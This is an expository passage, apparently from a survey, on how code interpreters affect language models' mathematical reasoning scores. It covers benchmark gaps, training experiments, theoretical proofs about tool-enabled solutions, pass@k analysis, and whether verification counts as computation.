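Cheng and colleagues compared two open models with tools on AIME 2025, and both GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 99.2%. GPT-OSS-120B used the tool at least once on 99.7% of problems, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 66.4%. This measure differs from Code Usage Frequency, which counts executions. The paper does not say that these rates come from AIME 2025 alone.

With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, 99.2% means two wrong answers in 240. Both models have too little room to improve for the test to show whether frequent tool use helps. Without a closed-book score, we also can't tell whether MiniMax needed the tool on the two thirds of problems where it used it.

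The two models also scored within a point of each other on harder tests, with 92.5% and 91.7% on HMMT 2025, another competition, and 77.3% and 76.3% on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. A ceiling effect can't explain the small gap on IMOAnswerBench, where both scores are well below 100%. MiniMax may have been good at choosing when to call the tool, or many of GPT-OSS's calls may have been unnecessary.

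### Training can change the gap from either side

Training can widen the gap between a model's scores with and without tools mainly by lowering the score without them. Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on worked solutions that used code. On BeyondAIME, its score with tools rose from 50.3% to 53.5%, but its score without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, so the gap went from −4.0 to +19.4 points. Without tools, the model often wrote programs anyway, made up their output and continued from it until it ran out of tokens. Adding text-only solutions to the training data brought the score without tools back up to 49.0%.

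The finished models, called TRICE, had further training on a mixture of solutions and then reinforcement learning. The paper, which comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, gives paired scores for them. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter version:

| Test | No tools | Tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 99.2% | +10.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 81.7% | 92.5% | +10.8 |
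| BeyondAIME | 71.0% | 82.5% | +11.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 72.3% | 80.3% | +8.0 |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% | +16.7 |

This model was trained from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which scored 8.0 points lower on BeyondAIME with tools than without. Training raised the score without tools by about 5 points and the score with tools by 24.5, so the change in the gap was not due to the model getting worse at working in text. The lower score with tools before training reflected how the model used the tool, and could not have shown that computation was no help to it.

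The table is better documented than most guides to what the model can't compute. The description of the set-up specifies eight attempts per question, a maximum length of 80,000 tokens, up to 128 tool calls, and a Python sandbox that keeps its variables between calls. It omits how the script extracted and graded the answers, whether the sandbox could reach the internet, and whether program output counted towards the token limit. The model wrote shorter solutions with tools, so its higher score with them did not come from using more tokens.

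### Verification and backtracking in recorded solutions

Recorded solutions, or traces, show what models do with an interpreter. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, June 2026) compared traces from three models of about 8 billion parameters on SymBench, a set of symbolic reasoning tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 10.3%.

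A larger language model labelled the behaviour in each trace. Qwen3-8B checked intermediate results in at least 96% of its solutions, more often than the other two models. It backtracked, or abandoned a failed approach, in 44% of its solutions, compared with 9% and 7% for the others. Stronger reasoning with code was therefore associated with more checking and backtracking.

That is a correlation across three models that differ in their training in many other ways. Qwen3-8B's habit of checking its work may be a result of its being a better model, not the cause. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues therefore also intervened in two ways.

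They first extended the models' reasoning by inserting a word such as "check", "wait" or "let" each time a model was about to stop thinking. Inserting "check" twice left Qwen3-8B's mathematics score almost unchanged (28.9% before, 28.8% after), while "let" raised it by about a point. Qwen3-4B did worse with each of the three words. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 18.6% to 23.9% with "check" but did slightly better with "let", so the extra reasoning may have mattered more than being prompted to check.

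In the other intervention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the example solutions in the training data to include more verification, backtracking, subgoals and reasoning backwards from the goal. The models were trained on these solutions and then with reinforcement learning using an interpreter. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Standard training | With rewritten examples |
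|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.7% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2% | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8% | 74.0% | 65.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.8 points over standard training (the paper's 10.7% is the relative gain). The coding model's 1.2-point gain could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B lost 8.4 points, even though its traces contained the intended behaviours.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suggest that the rewritten examples disrupted habits Qwen3-8B already had. After training on them, the model used words like "wait" and "check" less often than after standard training. Its answers also became much shorter in the initial stage of training, but this happened with the standard examples too. When they started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet learned to reason at length, the rewritten examples raised the average by about 7% in the initial stage.

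The training experiment is better evidence about causes than the comparison of traces, but it changes more than the four behaviours. Claude, a strong model, rewrote the solutions and may also have improved the code or the explanations. A useful control would have been solutions that Claude rewrote without adding checks. All of these scores come from runs with tools, so they don't show whether the same training would have helped as much in text-only runs.

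Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often waste effort by redoing in text the calculations their programs have already done. The models also tended to work through a long calculation in text before writing any code, then use the code only to confirm the result. In 30 solutions to AIME problems, the researchers inserted hints where this happened, either to switch to Python or not to doubt its arithmetic. They left checks of the code's logic alone.

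A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these 30 solutions averaged 77.8% with tools on five tests, compared with 77.5% for the original model without tools. The trained model used about 30% fewer tokens on AIME. Repeating the interpreter's calculations by hand had evidently added little accuracy. However, the hints also made the model write code earlier, so not all of the reduction in tokens came from dropping these checks.

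A model can also rely too much on its code. In a trace printed by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-Thinking was counting arrangements and got 2,420/32 = 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then wrote a program to check its work, but the program contained the same wrong assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, which hid the error. The model gave 75 as its answer. The correct count was 88, which TRICE-30B found by running code at several points in its solution.

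## What theory says tools add, and whether checking counts as computation

None of the experiments so far can prove that a network is unable to reach an answer in text. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (August 2025), Lin and Xu set out to prove mathematically that a model with a tool can reach some solutions that the same model can't reach without one.

### Enlarging the set of solutions

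A trajectory is everything that a system writes on a problem, including tool calls and their outputs. A model's support is the set of trajectories with a probability above zero. A language model normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so almost any text is in its support, and the set isn't very informative. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, the set of trajectories whose probability is at least some threshold ε.

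Lin and Xu took these definitions from earlier work on reinforcement learning. According to that work, rewarding a text-only model for right answers can shift probability among the trajectories in its support but can't add new ones. They argue that a tool does add new ones.

Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new input with a random string of m bits and gives the same string whenever the input comes up again. The argument has four steps:

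1. A problem asks for the oracle's output on some input.
2. The model with the tool sends the input to the oracle and copies the output.
3. The model without the tool has to guess among 2^m equally likely strings, so it is right with probability 2^−m.
4. The two models are otherwise identical. If the correct trajectory has probability p with the tool, it has probability p × 2^−m without it, and any ε between these values puts it in the first model's empirical support and outside the second's.

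With m = 20 and p = 0.5, the text-only model produces the trajectory about once in two million attempts. A threshold of one in a thousand would separate the two models, and increasing m can make the difference arbitrarily large.

The result depends on the tool returning information that the network doesn't have and can't work out. A random oracle is in effect a secret table whose entries can't be found by reasoning. Multiplication is different, because the answer follows from the question by a procedure that the network may know. The same is true of SHA-256, a real scrambling function that Lin and Xu mention as a practical counterpart of the oracle. Its steps are public, and a person could work through them on paper. The proof is therefore a better model of a search engine than of a calculator.

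The other half of the proof also has a gap. The theorem claims that every trajectory in the text-only model's empirical support is also in the tool model's. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can always answer without calling it. That keeps the probability of a text solution above zero, but not necessarily above ε. A model that solves a problem in prose 30% of the time might do so only 1% of the time once it has an interpreter, because it now writes code instead. GPT-4.1-mini's losses with a calculator showed that this happens in practice.

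### A limited number of tokens

Lin and Xu's second theorem is closer to ordinary mathematics. It assumes that a model could carry out a calculation in text, and concerns whether the written-out calculation would fit within a budget of B tokens. The budget covers the prompt, everything the model writes, and the tool's inputs and outputs. Two trajectories count as the same strategy if they use the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of producing a version of it that fits the budget.

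For example, how many whole numbers n from 1 to 10,000,000 make n² + n + 1 divisible by 7? One line of Python answers this by trying them all:

`print(sum((n*n + n + 1) % 7 == 0 for n in range(1, 10_000_001)))`

It prints 2857143. If a model wrote out each check in ten tokens, it would need 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu's experiments allowed 16,384, which is enough for about 1,600 checks. Raising the upper limit tenfold adds one digit to the program and 900 million tokens to the text. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which the loop fits as code but not as prose. (The theorem as printed has one size that works for every budget, but the proof chooses the size after the budget.)

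But this problem also has a short solution in text. The remainders repeat every seven numbers, and exactly two numbers in each run of seven pass the test. Ten million is 1,428,571 full runs with three numbers left over, one of which passes, so the answer is 2 × 1,428,571 + 1 = 2,857,143.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about strategies, and the shortcut is a different strategy from trying every number. Benchmarks, however, score the answer regardless of how the model got it, so the theorem implies a difference in scores only where no short text solution exists or the model can't find one.

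It also assumes that the code stays short as the problem grows. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations, which a single library call can solve. But the system has a million coefficients, which use up the budget in both arms if they are in the prompt, so the example works only if a formula or a file supplies them.

Neither theorem helps estimate the gain on MATH. Both prove that suitable problems exist, but the gain depends on how many MATH problems are of that kind and how often the model would have solved them in text. Most MATH problems come from competitions for students working by hand, so nearly all should have a solution that fits easily into 16,384 tokens. The circuit task, where GPT-5.6 Sol needed a tool to get through 255 terms, is much closer to the theorem's conditions.

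### When any of k samples may be right

Since the theorems concern what is possible, Lin and Xu tested them with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that all k are wrong.

They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to use Python and drew 256 samples per problem. They used two years of AIME problems and 512 of the hardest Omni-MATH problems that a script can grade.

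| Test | Samples (k) | Tool | Text only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 15.0 |
| | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 16.6 |
| | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 10.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 15.4 |
| | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% | 13.7 |

On AIME 2024, more than half of the gap disappears with enough samples, and the remaining 6.7 points are two problems out of 30. The AIME is also a poor test at large k because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

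The Omni-MATH result is stronger evidence for Lin and Xu's claim. The tool model solved 79 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and missed 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model solved. The text-only model still solved 81% of the problems the tool model solved, and eight text samples contained a right answer about as often as one sample with the tool.

The conference abstract of *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* describes such problems as "fundamentally out of reach for pure-text models". Failure in all 256 attempts does not establish that. It is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2% per attempt, and the 16,384-token limit may have cut off solutions that would have been right. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B in text only, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It scored 44.6% on AIME 2024,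 and its answers averaged 9,296 tokens, so many of them must have hit the limit. Lin and Xu's text-only score of 63.3% with a higher limit suggests that allowing more tokens helps, and even 16,384 may not have been enough.

It is also unclear whether the two models had comparable training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model by the same method, but they label the baseline in this comparison "Qwen3 8B" and the tool model "RL trained". If the baseline had no further training, part of the gap comes from the training. That would matter most at k = 1, because earlier studies found that reinforcement learning on text improves pass@1 much more than pass@k at large k.

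### Reach and reliability

Bai and colleagues had avoided this problem three months earlier by varying training and tool use separately. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning with a code interpreter, each time with and without code, on the AIME and on the olympiad problems of OlymMATH. Code gave higher pass@k than text on all four test sets. At large k, the model had the highest pass@k before reinforcement learning, with a prompt that let it use code.

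So the interpreter let this model solve more problems at least once, while training mainly made it solve those problems more consistently. The comparison between the two untrained arms is cleaner than Lin and Xu's because the weights are the same and only the prompt and the interpreter differ. It still doesn't separate the effect of arithmetic from the effects of error messages and checks.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) formally define this distinction in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. A change expands a model's capability if the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve before with any number of samples. It improves efficiency if the model could already solve the problem and now does so more often per attempt. They studied training with a search tool, and used 100 MATH-500 problems without any tool as a control. With 64 samples per problem, the model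 solved 84 problems before training and 84 after, but it lost three and gained three others. Evidently, a few percent of problems can change from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, without any real change in ability. This could account for all of the 1.8% of problems that Lin and Xu's model lost, but not for the 15.4% that it gained.

Under the formal definition, however, no finite experiment can show that tools expand the set of problems a model can solve, and a model that gives every answer some tiny probability can already "solve" everything. In practice, the difference between reach and reliability depends on how many answers one samples.

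### Problems that don't look computational

To test whether the tool helped only with calculation, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each Omni-MATH problem suits an algorithm. A problem scores 5 if a textbook algorithm solves it directly, and 1 if it is abstract and computation can't solve it. The tool model's lead was largest on high-scoring problems, but it also led by about 9 points at k = 256 on problems rated 2.5 or below. Lin and Xu conclude that the tool's benefits extend to problems that need abstract insight.

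The ratings describe the problem and its standard solution, which may not be how the model solved it. A problem may call for an elegant proof, but if a program can find the answer by trying small cases, the model can skip the proof because only the final answer counts. The tool then helped by computing, even though the intended solution involved very little computation.

Lin and Xu also read the model's solutions and found three uses of code. Each of their examples shows a different one:

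- In the first, the model reasons its way to something a program can search. One problem concerns polygons with m sides of one length and n of another, inscribed in a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The model derived an equation in text, then had Python test all 10,000 pairs of m and n up to 100, which gave 940.
- In the second, it explores and verifies. The model guessed from a simple case that the answer to a problem about complex roots was √3, computed the roots of several other polynomials, and then turned to algebra for a general argument.
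- In the third, it hands over a tedious calculation, such as finding the coordinates of points in a triangle.

They give no counts, so we can't tell how much each use contributed to the gain. But one of their training experiments shows that using code more isn't enough by itself to raise accuracy. When they rewarded the model for calling the interpreter earlier, the average number of code rounds on AIME 2025 rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy did not change measurably. This is better evidence on Code Usage Frequency than the 2023 comparison of four prompts, because those prompts also differed in other ways.

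### Is a check computation?

Lin and Xu's scale labels its lowest level "non-computational". Yet an interpreter only runs programs, so any help its output gives on such a problem must come from computation. Whether the gain is "computational" depends on whether one counts exploring and checking as computation.

On one view, a check that the interpreter runs is exact computation like any other, so verification is part of the tool's effect. Lin and Xu take this view in an appendix, where their tools include unit tests, algebra checkers and a Python session used only to validate an answer, because these rule out wrong solutions using few tokens.

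In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) present a theorem about judging whether a + b = c when a and b are below M. They argue that a model without a tool must store an amount of information from its training data that grows like M³, while a model that can run the addition needs to store none. This lower bound can hold only for a model that treats every sum as a separate fact, because a model that has learned column addition needs no such table. In their experiment on checking sums, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model stayed accurate without code as the sums got longer. The 1-billion-parameter version became less accurate, but running code largely fixed this.

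In the main experiment, a small model wrote 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, then wrote code to check the calculations in each solution and discarded those that failed. A second verifier chose among the rest. The filter raised accuracy, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama using it beat a single answer from the 8-billion-parameter version. The filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, but lowered the score in geometry.

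The same experiment supports the opposite view, that such a gain measures error detection and doesn't show that the network couldn't compute the answer. The filter can only remove solutions, so whenever it turned a wrong final answer into a right one, the right answer was already in one of the 64 solutions the model had written in text.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it appears to come from someone else. The shortfall averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, according to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). If one word can prompt a model to find its mistake, an unexpected number from an interpreter may do the same, even when the model could easily have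 calculated that number itself.

Many checks also find nothing to correct. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that run code while reasoning about images. On reasoning tasks, a language-model judge classed 47.7% of one model's tool use as confirming what the model had already concluded, and 40.4% as contributing new and correct information. Across all tasks, 59.7% of the contributions the judge considered genuine came on problems the model also solved when it was not allowed to use tools.

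The first view describes what the interpreter did, while the second describes what the network lacked. Reading the measured gap as a list of things the network can't compute requires the second view, under which a check counts as computational help only if the network would have got it wrong in text. How often that happens varies with the kind of check.

**Multiplying large numbers.** Suppose a model works out 4,837 × 6,291 in text and gets 30,419,567. The natural way to check this with code is to multiply again, which gives 30,429,567. This check exposes the error and supplies the answer, so both views attribute the gain to exact computation. The network may still be able to multiply, but unreliably. Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, which fit easily into a normal token limit. If a model got each one right 99.9% of the time, independently, and made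 no other mistakes, it would get the whole product right 67% of the time. The gap between its scores with and without code would then measure its reliability rather than whether it can multiply.

Suppose a problem asks for the largest solution of x³ − 5x² + 2x + 8 = 0 and the model answers 3. A program substitutes 3 and prints −4, so the answer is wrong, and the model tries again and finds 4. The second view is much more convincing here. Any model that does well on GSM8K can work out 27 − 45 + 6 + 8 in text, and the result doesn't reveal the right root. The check gave the model a reason to try again, and the benefit depends on how often the next attempt succeeds, as in the retry formula. Checking a root to ten decimal places would be different, because the model might well get the substitution wrong in text.

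One could separate these possibilities by having the model in the closed-book arm substitute the same candidate answer and write out the arithmetic. GPT-4's checks in words did not test this, because the model could approve a total without adding anything up.

If a model writes `print(93 + 39` and forgets the closing bracket, Python stops before it adds anything. The error message comes from an exact computation, since a parser detected the missing bracket, but it contains no mathematics from the problem. A model in the closed-book arm can't make this mistake, so repairing it only removes a disadvantage of writing code.

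Bai and colleagues counted failed programs, whatever the error, in 960 solutions to AIME problems. About 5% of the correct solutions and 4% of the wrong ones included a failed program but ended with one that ran. In another 34.5% of the correct solutions, the last program failed, so the model must have found the answer in text or from an earlier program. Bai and colleagues suggest that error messages can help by making the model reconsider its approach. Counting the repair of a missing bracket as computational help would be odd, though, because a model that made more typing mistakes in Python would then seem to need more help with its mathematics.
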